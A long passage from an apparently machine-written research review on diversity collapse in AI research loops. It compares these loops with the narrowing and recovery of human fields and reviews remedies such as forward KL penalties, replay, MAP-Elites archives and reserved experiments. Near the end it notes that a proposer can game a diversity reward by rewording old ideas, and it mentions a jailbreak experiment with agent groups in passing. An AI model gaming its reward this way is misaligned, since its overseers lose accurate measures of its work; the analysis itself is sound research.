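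How much the loop loses by dropping the direction depends on whether the proposer returns to it. Suppose the direction would have doubled the loop's gains for 500 rounds after the discovery. If the proposer still writes such an idea about once every 100 rounds, the loop loses roughly 100 rounds' worth of ordinary gains before it tries one again. The direction's share can then recover quickly if its ideas pass much more often than others. If the proposer never writes such an idea again, the loop loses 500 rounds' worth of ordinary gains.

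## How human research fields narrow and recover

Human researchers also learn from accepted ideas. Students read published papers, reviewers decide which new papers to publish, and those papers shape what the next students work on. If this cycle narrows human fields too, how they recover may show what AI research loops lack.

The comparison is imperfect because people also learn from failed experiments, conversations and unpublished work. The evidence on human fields comes from citations, keywords and abstracts, whereas most studies of loops count the ideas a model proposes. These measures can't establish whether loops narrow more than human fields do, but they can help compare the causes.

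### Large fields keep citing the same papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found signs that fields with more researchers explore fewer directions, although in principle they should explore more. Using 90 million papers from 241 subjects, they compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many.

Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and again in the next, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same. The typical correlation was 0.25 for a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000. They called a paper disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. The share of disruptive papers fell from 49 percent at the smaller field size to 13 percent at the larger.

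They suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by relating it to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to famous ones. When many new ideas arrive at once, they also compete for attention, and none has time to spread through the whole field. Papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 percent typically took nine years to do so in a small field and less than a year in the largest. An idea whose value emerges slowly therefore has little chance in a large field, much like a training change that helps only in long runs.

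All of this evidence is correlational. In their supplementary material, Chu and Evans consider the reverse explanation, that small fields grow because they try several approaches and settle on a fruitful one. Field size still predicted the pattern after they accounted for the passage of time. Even experienced researchers cited famous papers more often when their field was publishing more, so the change did not come only from new generations of researchers. But Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes. Citations also measure attention rather than the range of research, since researchers can cite the same ten papers at the start of very different work.

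### Newcomers after a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides better evidence of cause by studying what happens when a field suddenly loses its leader. Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They followed 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. Since the timing of a death rarely depends on the state of a subfield, later differences between the two groups are probably effects of the death.

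Relative to the comparison group, papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The increase grew over time and fully offset the decline after five years.

Most of the new work came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the dead scientist's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different and more recent literature. Their work was also unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the less-cited three-quarters showed no clear increase.

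The study by Azoulay and colleagues is good evidence that a human field can neglect valuable directions for years and later take them up. But they measured a change of direction, which isn't necessarily an increase in diversity. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they must have done less work in other subfields. The recovery also depended on researchers who had trained elsewhere.

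It is less clear why these people had stayed away. Few of the 452 scientists could have blocked rivals directly, because in the five years before their deaths only three sat on grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health and another three edited journals. Newcomers entered mainly where the dead scientist had been especially eminent, which suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge a famous person. They were less likely to enter where many of the scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations, because the subfields may have differed in other ways. The pattern may also differ outside the life sciences, for example in fields that depend on a few very expensive machines.

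### Computer science after its breakthroughs

Computer science, the field that builds research loops, has become more concentrated. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, meaning words prominent there but uncommon in other abstracts. They then counted how many papers shared each keyword each year and calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all keywords are equally common and close to 1 when a few dominate.

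The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent. Of researchers' moves between AI, computer systems and theory, 54 percent ended in AI.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the life cycle of ideas, using each noun in a title or abstract to stand for an idea. An idea counted as new when it first appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. It counted as dead after three years of failing this test, but it could later return.

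Breakthroughs seem to widen a research field before it narrows. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and again after the Transformer, then declined both times. The number of active ideas climbed towards a plateau after each breakthrough and then fell below it. The drop was slight after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer.

Structural biology went through similar waves. A large burst of new ideas accompanied improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which images molecules at very low temperatures. A smaller burst followed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But the number of active ideas grew strongly after AlphaFold, probably because it let researchers return to old problems they had nearly given up on.

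Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough uses up some of the diversity that the next one needs. Their data are consistent with this but can't establish it, for several reasons:

- There is no comparison field that resembled computer science but had no Transformer. Investment, computing power and industry hiring changed at the same time.
- Nouns are a rough substitute for ideas. A new name for an old method counts as a new idea, while an old word with a new technical meaning, such as "attention", does not.
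- An idea can disappear from abstracts because it has become too familiar to mention.
- The data cover only three cycles, and the one that began with large language models is too recent to judge.

Growth in the literature could also raise the Gini coefficient by adding rare keywords. This probably does not explain the whole increase, because the coefficient stayed flat through 27 earlier years of growth. The study also does not show whether the abandoned ideas were worth keeping, which is a harder problem. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict which ideas will lead to the next breakthrough.

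*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also found that computer science has narrowed, but differs on the timing. It measured how much papers differ, on average, in their mix of words or technical terms. Topic diversity in computer science fell almost linearly, starting long before 2022, and the decline has slowed slightly since 2021. Diversity in physics and mathematics hardly changed. The health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, but much of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, so some apparent losses of ideas are changes in how people write.

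Lu and colleagues also simulated a loop resembling human research. Each of 100 scientists wrote papers near their current interests, and their interests then shifted towards what they had written. Accepted papers counted ten times as much as rejected ones in this shift. Five scientists with similar interests submitted ten times as many papers as the others. When the simulation gave scientists who submitted more papers a larger share of the reviewing, as several major conferences now do, accepted papers clustered more tightly around the interests of those five.

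The simulation shows how a sensible rule could narrow a field, but not how much such a rule actually narrows one. Its reviewers weighted a paper's closeness to their own interests 7.5 times as heavily as its quality, so some concentration was almost certain.

### Natural science papers that use AI

Scientists' own use of AI may also be narrowing their work. The best-known evidence is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained for the task identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent. Most of these used older methods for finding patterns in data, so the study is better evidence about AI as a tool for analysis than about AI as a source of ideas.

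Hao and colleagues' main result was that AI papers covered a 4.63 percent smaller range than other papers. They took random batches of papers, converted the titles and abstracts to embeddings, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The figure is a difference in this radius and doesn't mean that scientists studied 4.63 percent fewer topics. The radius depends on a single outlying paper, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a measure of entropy, which uses the whole batch.

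Hao and colleagues also reported that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22 percent less often when that work used AI. They treat this as a drop in engagement between scientists, and suggest that researchers focus on popular AI results without building on each other's follow-up work. The measure covers only citations, so it doesn't show that scientists talk or collaborate less.

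These figures compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so they don't necessarily show the effect of AI on science. Scientists can use AI most easily where data are plentiful, and data availability was the main factor that Hao and colleagues could link to the concentration. They acknowledge that they could not fully identify cause and effect.

More than 99 percent of the papers did not use AI, so a narrow set of AI papers also doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed. For that to happen, AI work would have to displace research on other topics. Scientists have an incentive to switch to AI work, because those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Part of that advantage may exist because productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI, although an advantage remained when the researchers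 compared people with similar early careers.

### Whether grant reviewers correct for familiar ideas

Language models learn from published papers and public descriptions of funded projects, so researchers who use them to write grant proposals may bring accepted ideas back into the next round of applications. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,700 confidential proposals from two US universities to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and 131,000 public awards from the same agencies.

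A study of NSF and NIH grant abstracts used word choice to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited. It then measured how much each abstract differed from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, and ranked the abstracts by this difference. Abstracts with more language model use tended to be less distinctive, among both proposals and awards. Among awards, abstracts with high use (the 75th percentile) ranked about five percentile points lower than those with low use (the 25th) at the NSF, and about four points lower at the NIH.

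The analysis compared each investigator's abstracts with one another, which rules out stable differences between people, such as talent or a preference for safe topics, as an explanation. But an investigator might rely on a model more for routine projects, in which case the choice of project would explain the result. A model may also have made the wording more conventional without changing the idea, as the stock phrases did in the health and life sciences. Qian and colleagues note that their method can't detect when a researcher got an idea from a model but wrote the abstract alone.

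Heavy use of a language model was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher for proposals at the NIH, and had no significant relationship with success at the NSF. If reviewers had marked proposals down for familiar ideas, heavy use should have lowered the chance of success, so neither result suggests that review offset the loss of distinctiveness.

The analysis related success to the use of language models, not to distinctiveness, so it doesn't prove that NIH reviewers prefer familiar ideas. Reviewers may have found the proposals clearer. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian says the team can only speculate about the reason. One possibility is that reviewers favour incremental projects that reliably lead to papers. NIH grants with high use of language models did produce about 5 percent more papers, but not significantly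 more highly cited ones. But the grants started in 2023 or 2024, so important results may not have had time to appear.

### Many researchers and many copies

Human fields narrow, and their filters don't reliably prevent it, but these fields may still have protections that research loops lack. One is the number of people involved. The computer science papers that Lu and colleagues collected had 5.3 million authors, who differ in training, experience and taste, whereas a loop typically uses one model or a few.

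The independence of researchers matters more here than how many there are. Suppose that each of 500 independent researchers has a 1 percent chance of trying a neglected direction. The chance that nobody tries it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Now suppose that 500 copies of one model share a habit that has a 50 percent chance of ruling the direction out. If it doesn't, each copy has a 2 percent chance of trying it. Each copy's overall chance is still 1 percent, but the chance that none of them tries the direction is just over 50 percent, and adding copies can't reduce it below half.

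Real researchers and models both fall between these extremes. Model-generated ideas are more alike than human papers in most comparisons, but nobody has measured how many independent researchers a group of copies of a model is equivalent to. Researchers may also become less independent if they consult the same few models.

The best-supported difference between human research fields and a closed AI training loop is that only human fields get new entrants. Azoulay and colleagues showed that outsiders can redirect a field. Replacing a retrained idea-proposing model with a copy from before retraining would restore its original tendencies but would not bring in knowledge from another field.

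But newcomers don't always add variety. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of active authors explains nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers. AI-related categories accounted for 70.5 percent of the increase on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. Computer science therefore narrowed while its population grew quickly. The newcomers in the life sciences brought literature from elsewhere, but people who enter a field because of its dominant approach have less reason to do so.

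### Credit and rival schools

Human researchers have a reason to avoid crowded topics because rewards go to whoever makes a discovery first, whereas the reward in the recipe experiment by Si and colleagues didn't penalize repetition. This difference is documented, but its effect on diversity is mostly conjecture, because the argument for it comes from the models of divided scientific labour described earlier.

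Evidence from real fields partly contradicts this. Computer scientists kept moving into AI as it became more crowded, and natural scientists who used AI received more citations than those who didn't. Being first may matter less to a career than working on a widely read topic. A loop's designers can also change its reward much more easily than anyone can change how scientists earn credit.

Rival schools of thought may also protect a field from narrowing. Lu and colleagues point out that the approach now dominating AI spent decades as a minority programme after most of the field had abandoned it. A school can survive in the minority because it has its own students, meetings and sources of money, and doesn't need to win every comparison with the majority.

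Groups of agents with different starting points stayed apart in the April study by Wen and colleagues, but not in the later jailbreak experiment. There is no comparable measurement for human schools of thought, and the famous cases are a biased sample because historians pay more attention to minorities that turned out to be right. Human schools plausibly last longer than groups of agents, but this is conjecture.

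### New data, speed and old papers

Scientists sometimes find things they weren't looking for, and a new instrument can open up directions nobody had considered. The burst of new ideas around cryo-electron microscopy fits this pattern. Hao and colleagues argue that AI will broaden science only if it helps gather new kinds of data, instead of just analysing existing data.

A loop that runs experiments can also get surprising results, but many loops record only a score. If a change to a training recipe makes the model behave strangely without affecting its score, the proposer receives no record of the behavior. The effect on diversity is again conjecture, since one wave of ideas in structural biology is weak evidence. A loop that recorded more about its experiments might preserve diversity much better.

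AI research could narrow much faster than human fields narrow or recover. Keyword concentration in computer science took eight years to rise from 0.26 to 0.33, and newcomers in the life sciences took about five years to replace the lost output. In the earlier example, 20 rounds of selection cut a direction from half of the proposals to 2.5 percent. Those rounds would take a little over eight hours at the recipe experiment's pace of 25 minutes per training run, counting only training time.

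Most of what helps human fields recover happens over years, such as new instruments, retirements and researchers arriving from other fields. A fast AI training loop may go through thousands of rounds before anything comparable reaches it. But it can also retest an abandoned direction in an afternoon, which few human fields can do. Nobody has yet directly compared how long human fields and AI loops take to recover.

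Old papers remain available after researchers lose interest in them. An AI training loop can store its old ideas just as well, and an archive of every proposal would be more complete than the scientific literature, which leaves out most failures.

Keeping ideas in the literature does little if nobody looks at them. Chu and Evans found that in the largest fields, the most-cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just outside the top 1 percent lost about 17 percent of their citations a year, and those further down lost about a quarter. A paper that started with 100 citations a year and lost a quarter each year would get about six a year after ten years. In structural biology, researchers returned to ideas that had been in the literature all along after AlphaFold made them easier to study.

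## Ways to keep rare directions alive

The fifth premise is that nothing restores the research directions a loop has dropped. Whether this is true depends on how people build the loop. They can change how they train the proposer, how the loop searches, how many models take part and what outside input the loop receives. Researchers have tested most remedies of these kinds only on mathematics and code, and many of the tests measured scores instead of the range of ideas.

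### Penalties for dropping what the original model could do

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning usually uses the reverse KL divergence, but some researchers prefer the forward version. If a direction has share *p*₀ᵢ in the original model's proposals and *p*ᵢ in the current model's, the two are

reverse KL = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *p*₀ᵢ)

forward KL = Σ *p*₀ᵢ ln(*p*₀ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Reverse KL weights each direction by how often the current model proposes it, so a direction that has vanished adds almost nothing. Suppose the original model proposes one direction 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent. If the current model never proposes the second, reverse KL is only about 0.01. Forward KL weights each direction by how often the original model proposes it, and it grows without limit as the current model's share for the second direction approaches zero.

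With a forward penalty of strength β, the best achievable share of a direction with reward *r*ᵢ is

*p*ᵢ = β*p*₀ᵢ / (λ − *r*ᵢ)

where λ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. In the earlier example, two directions started out equally common and had rewards of 1 and 0.9. A reverse penalty with β = 0.01 left the second with less than 0.005 percent of the proposals. A forward penalty of the same strength leaves it with 4.8 percent. The protection is still limited. If the second direction's reward is 0 instead of 0.9, its share falls to 0.5 percent, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that weak forward penalties also tend to favour concentrated outputs.

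In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a forward penalty only to easy questions. Before training, they sampled the original model's answers to every question. On questions it almost always got right, they trained the model only to keep giving its original answers, and on harder questions they used the reward alone. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k over ordinary GRPO on mathematics and database queries. Models trained with a reverse penalty, or with none, could still solve only about 85 percent of the problems they had solved before.

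Other comparisons disagree about whether forward or reverse KL is better. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports a clear advantage for forward KL, though it measured the distance from a modified copy of the current model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than was useful.

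The main drawback of a forward penalty is that it protects bad ideas as well as good ones. If half of the original model's answers to a problem are wrong, a penalty with β = 0.1 leaves 4.8 percent of the trained model's answers wrong even after ideal training. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a gap exists for both versions. A loop could limit protection to ideas that passed the filter, but then a direction would get no protection if the filter missed its good ideas.

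### Replaying earlier solutions

Once an approach becomes rare, ordinary training seldom brings it back. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated 900 training runs in which two groups of answers earned the same reward. In 92.4 percent of the runs, one group became so rare that batches averaged fewer than one example of it. Only 2.6 percent of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates.

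One remedy is to store solutions from the original model and train on them again later. Researchers sampled 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and kept a few correct ones that differed from one another. During reinforcement learning, a stored solution affected training only if the model had become less likely to produce it.

With selective replay, a model of 0.5 billion parameters averaged 46.9 percent pass@8 on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.4 percent for GRPO, and pass@1 was nearly the same. Replaying the stored solutions all the time reduced pass@1 from 24.8 to 21.7 percent. The gain from selective replay is small, but the comparison suggests that replay should be used only to correct losses.

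How long to keep solutions depends on the goal. *DyJR* (2026) describes a method that keeps successful solutions from only the last eight training steps. The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 29.8 to 34.1 percent. When the researchers kept solutions for 64 steps, accuracy was only 30.9 percent. But a short memory can't restore a direction that disappeared hundreds of rounds ago.

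Storing plenty of solutions early also helped, because variety fell sharply in the first few steps. A research loop could do this with little extra work by saving its first batches of experiments, which it has to run anyway.

### Training for coverage

Fine-tuning can also directly increase the variety of a model's output. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) asked a model for five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it the earlier ones and requesting something different. They then fine-tuned the model on all five, presenting each as a response to the problem alone. The model learned to give varied solutions without seeing its earlier answers, which it had needed before.

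On three sets of programming problems, pass@100 rose by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on five independently written solutions changed it by between −3.4 and +1.8 points. The correct programs also differed more in structure, so the model wasn't just renaming variables. Across the tests, the new model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original model never solved in 200 attempts. But pass@1 fell by about two points on two of the sets and six on the third.

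Fithian and colleagues tested only one cycle, and only on code. For research ideas, the method can teach a model only as much variety as the prompt produces. The number of distinct ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet levelled off even when it was given all its earlier titles, so the fine-tuned model would probably reach a similar limit.

Another method assigns approaches during training. Huang and colleagues had a second model describe several strategies for each problem. They then trained the main model on a separate group of attempts for each strategy and penalized any strategy that improved much faster than the others. Accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with strong alternatives. Like assigning research topics to agents, this method protects only what is on the list.

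### Rewarding the best of a batch

A laboratory that needs one excellent result can train for that instead of for a high average. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, replaced the average reward with

log(average of e^(β*R*))

where *R* is the reward of an attempt. A very small β gives the same preferences as the average, and a very large β counts only the best attempt.

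In the earlier example, a safe idea always gains 1 and a bold idea has a 10 percent chance of gaining 10, so their average gains are equal. With β = 0.5, however, e^(β*R*) is 1.65 for the safe idea and averages 15.7 for the bold one, so training strongly favours bold ideas. They would keep a large advantage even if their chance of success fell to 9 percent, which would make their average gain lower than the safe idea's.

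Yuksekgonul and colleagues used this objective to train an open model on one problem at a time. The loop kept an archive of solutions and chose one as the starting point for each group of attempts. It ranked a stored solution by the best result anyone had reached from it, plus a bonus proportional to

√(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*)

where *T* is the total number of times the loop has built on any solution and *n* is the number of times it has built on this one or its descendants. After 99 expansions, an unused solution has ten times the bonus of an equally ranked one that the loop has used nine times.

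The table shows how the parts affected the search for a fast program on a graphics processor. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starting point for new attempts | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of batch | Archive, with bonus | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Archive, with bonus | 1,986 |
| No training | Archive, with bonus | 2,061 |
| Best of batch | Archive, 10 percent random choice | 1,329 |
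| Best of batch | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Training on the average reward added very little. The new objective helped a lot, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions. This suggests that changing the objective alone would not have fixed the recipe experiment by Si and colleagues, where the proposer started from the same code every time. However, the tasks were different, and each row seems to come from a single run.

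The method set new records on most of the problems the researchers tried in mathematics, programming and biology, for around 500 dollars per run, but it doesn't necessarily preserve a range of directions. *CURIO* (2026) points out that a large β can reduce exploration of directions that score poorly now but are promising. Any such loss affects only one problem if the laboratory starts the next with a fresh copy of the model, but that isn't possible in a loop meant to accumulate skill.

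### Archives that keep the best of each kind

Search methods can protect rare directions by limiting which ideas compete. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, the algorithm divides possible solutions into the cells of a grid according to their features. At each step it picks a stored solution, modifies it and finds the cell where the result belongs. It keeps the new solution if that cell is empty or if the new solution is better than the one already there. A weak idea of an unusual kind therefore survives until the search finds a better one of the same kind.

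Many systems combine this with separate populations, called islands. In *RankEvolve* (2026), each island has its own grid and evolves independently, and some of its best programs periodically move to neighbouring islands. A lower-scoring approach can therefore develop on one island for a while without competing against the leader on another. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes archives of this type as a core component of AlphaEvolve and similar systems.

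How well an archive protects research directions depends on what its cells represent. *RankEvolve* defines them by code length and edit distance from other programs, and *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses similar features. These features measure only surface diversity, so edits that all adjust the learning rate could fill several cells. A grid with one cell for each kind of change would work better, but someone has to define the kinds in advance.

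Protecting rare directions also takes effort away from the leading approach. If a loop chooses evenly among 20 occupied cells, each gets 5 percent of the attempts, however promising it looks. This may help explain why elaborate archives have disappointing average results.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search designs on three mathematical problems, using four models and more than 3.1 million attempts. The simplest design always modified the best solution so far. Versions of OpenEvolve, an open-source system with grids and islands, generally did worse than simpler designs that explored a little. Choosing some starting points from the whole search history helped with some problems and hurt with others.

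No design was reliably best, so Gupta and colleagues started several at once, stopped the weak runs early, and gave their remaining attempts to the strong ones. This worked better than choosing one design at random or splitting the attempts evenly. But stopping runs based on early results would remove directions that take a long time to produce good results.

Studies of machine learning research are also divided. *FML-bench* (2025) found that more varied exploration was associated with better results on five tasks. A larger version, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 tasks and found no significant link between solution diversity and final performance. Broad search tended to do better when improvements were scarce, and greedy search when they were plentiful. A loop may therefore need its archive most after the easy gains have run out, when it can no longer recover early ideas it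 didn't save.

### Merging models that lost different abilities

Separate loops may lose different directions by chance, so combining their models could recover some of the losses. The most common way to merge models is to average their weights. Gilestro trained three copies of a small language model to specialize in different kinds of puzzle and arithmetic. On easy tasks, a merged model scored 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. On harder tasks with a larger model, averaging only matched the best specialist at 0.41, whereas sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50.

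Merging models to preserve rare directions can dilute those directions if the merger averages the models' proposals. Suppose one of five proposers still suggests a direction 2 percent of the time and the other four never do. A merged model that averages their proposals would suggest it only 0.4 percent of the time. Keeping all five models and having each produce a fifth of the batch gives the same overall share at first, but one model still suggests the direction 2 percent of the time, so later retraining is less likely to eliminate it.

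Repeated merging can also reduce accuracy. In a six-generation test, models that had to merge with a contemporary every time fell to an accuracy of 0.27, while models that never merged reached about 0.80. Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier gave 0.66. All these tests measured skills with checkable answers, so it is unclear whether merging would restore a model's lost tendency to propose certain research ideas.

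### Using models from different developers

Models from different companies are trained on different data, so they may have different blind spots. *DEI* (2026) uses several language models to modify programs in a MAP-Elites search, and argues that many parallel calls to one model add only random variation.

Studies disagree about how much variety mixing models adds. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different families gave very similar answers to 100 open-ended questions. For example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the analysis with 15 models and found no such concentration. It also argues that the original study used answers to different questions as its baseline for similarity, which makes almost any two answers to the same question look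 alike. Neither study used research ideas. Tang and Yang did, and found that mixing models closed about a third of the gap with human papers.

The choice of models can matter more than the number. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, Mistral's model produced a narrow range of ideas, but they were very different from the other models' ideas, so adding it would probably widen the pool. Before paying for another model, a laboratory could measure how much that model's research ideas differ from those of the models it already uses.

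Differences between models may not last if the models learn from one another. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studied groups of models that train on their collective output. It found that diversity slowed their decline, but the groups could still degenerate. A shared filter makes this worse because it favours the same directions in every model.

### Human ideas and reserved experiments

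People can supply ideas that no model in the loop would propose. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a person choose the problem and a model suggest the solution, the product ideas were more varied than those from any other strategy they tested except people working without AI. Giving a model a specialized persona can also help. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) tested research ideas on seven topics and found that they were most varied when the model proposing them had such a persona. Giving the persona to the model critiquing the ideas improved quality but added little variety.

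Random drift requires surprisingly little fresh input to counteract. Gilestro showed that if *m* fresh samples join a much larger number of the loop's own ideas each round, diversity settles at about

D = (diversity of the fresh source) × 2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

Adding one fresh idea from the source each round preserves two-thirds of the source's diversity, and adding ten preserves 95 percent, no matter how many ideas the loop generates and adds.

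Selection is much harder to offset, because the effect of fresh ideas depends on their share of the training data. Suppose a loop trains on 1,000 ideas per round, ten of them fresh, and two directions are equally common among the fresh ones. With acceptance rates of 60 and 50 percent, the weaker direction settles at about 3 percent of ideas. It also makes sense to ask people for ideas in neglected directions instead of for ideas in general. In Gilestro's simulation, using all the fresh samples on one of ten topics saved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them over all ten saved 7 percent.

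New experimental results are another outside source, since they can contradict what the proposer expects, but there is little evidence that they help. Si and colleagues saw no significant early benefit from adding previous results to the retrained proposer's prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether detailed records of experiments keep more directions open than scores do.

A more direct remedy is to reserve some experiments for unpopular directions, whatever their recent scores. If 5 of the 100 experiments in each round rotate through 50 neglected directions, each direction gets one attempt every ten rounds. At a 10 percent success rate, a fair trial takes about 29 attempts, or 290 rounds. Testing five directions at a time would finish the first five trials in about 29 rounds.

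Experiments reserved for rare directions have to stay outside the ordinary competition. If their ideas join the same training set as the others, selection will again remove them from what the model proposes, though the reserved experiments can continue if something else supplies the ideas. The closest tests on research assigned topics or starting directions to agents. This widened the range of proposals but didn't always keep agents from converging on similar ideas.

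### Why a reward for diversity can fail

A simpler idea is to reward the proposer more for rare directions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the outcome's final probability proportional to its original reward. Two directions with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would end up at about 53 and 47 percent. Applying this to research ideas requires a reliable way to classify them by direction, and a proposer can exploit any weakness in that classification.

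The easiest way for a model to satisfy a diversity measure without producing new ideas is to reword old ones, as R-Zero's penalty on similar wording showed. Measures based on surprise have a related problem. *CURIO* gives a bonus for text that a second model predicts poorly, but according to its description, this does not establish that the content is new.

Rewarding diversity can also reward bad ideas, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In tests by Li, Galhotra and Cardie, one method that rewarded diversity reduced a small model's average pass@1 from 20.9 percent before training to 5.3 percent. The same method did not do this damage to a model three times as large, so the risk depends on the setting. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pushing a model towards eccentric product ideas spread the ideas outward but left the clusters in place. Rewarding variety only among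 ideas that pass the filter avoids rewarding nonsense, but it does not correct the filter's own mistakes.

### Detecting narrowing early

A project can check for narrowing by sorting its proposals into directions and tracking each direction's share. This takes little time. The full remedy by He and colleagues, which sorts and compares every edit, lengthened each round by about 1.4 percent. But tracking may not give much warning. On the instruction task, the gap between gains inside and outside the loop grew from about 0.05 to 0.17 between rounds 60 and 300, at almost the same time as entropy fell.

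Counting duplicates gives an estimate that needs no categories. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a pond from how often they catch the same one twice. If a model draws evenly from *T* possible ideas, the number of distinct ideas in *N* attempts is about

*U* = *T*(1 − e^(−*N*/*T*))

If 500 proposals contain 400 distinct ideas, the estimated total number of ideas, *T*, is about 1,080. If a later sample of 500 contains 300, *T* has fallen by more than half, to about 440, although the number of distinct ideas in the sample fell by only a quarter. Real models favour some ideas over others, so the estimate is more useful for tracking changes than for finding the true total.

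A project that retrains its proposer can save ideas from the original model and check how likely the current model is to write them. This in effect measures forward KL. *ARMOR* (2026) shows that reverse KL, the usual measure, is not enough. Strengthening the reverse KL penalty greatly reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly, a sign that the model was still dropping some of its original approaches. The saved ideas need to include rare directions, or the check won't detect their loss.

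Huang and colleagues developed a warning signal that needs no saved ideas. For each attempt in a batch, they calculate which changes to the model's output scores would make that attempt more likely, and write them as a vector *v*ᵢ. The signal is

‖Σ *v*ᵢ‖² / Σ ‖*v*ᵢ‖²

One measure of how similar a model's attempts are uses a vector for each attempt. It is about 1 when the attempts are unrelated and equals the number of attempts when all the vectors are the same. In mathematics experiments, it passed a threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy collapsed. Nobody has yet tried this measure on research proposals, where attempts might share a direction without having similar vectors.
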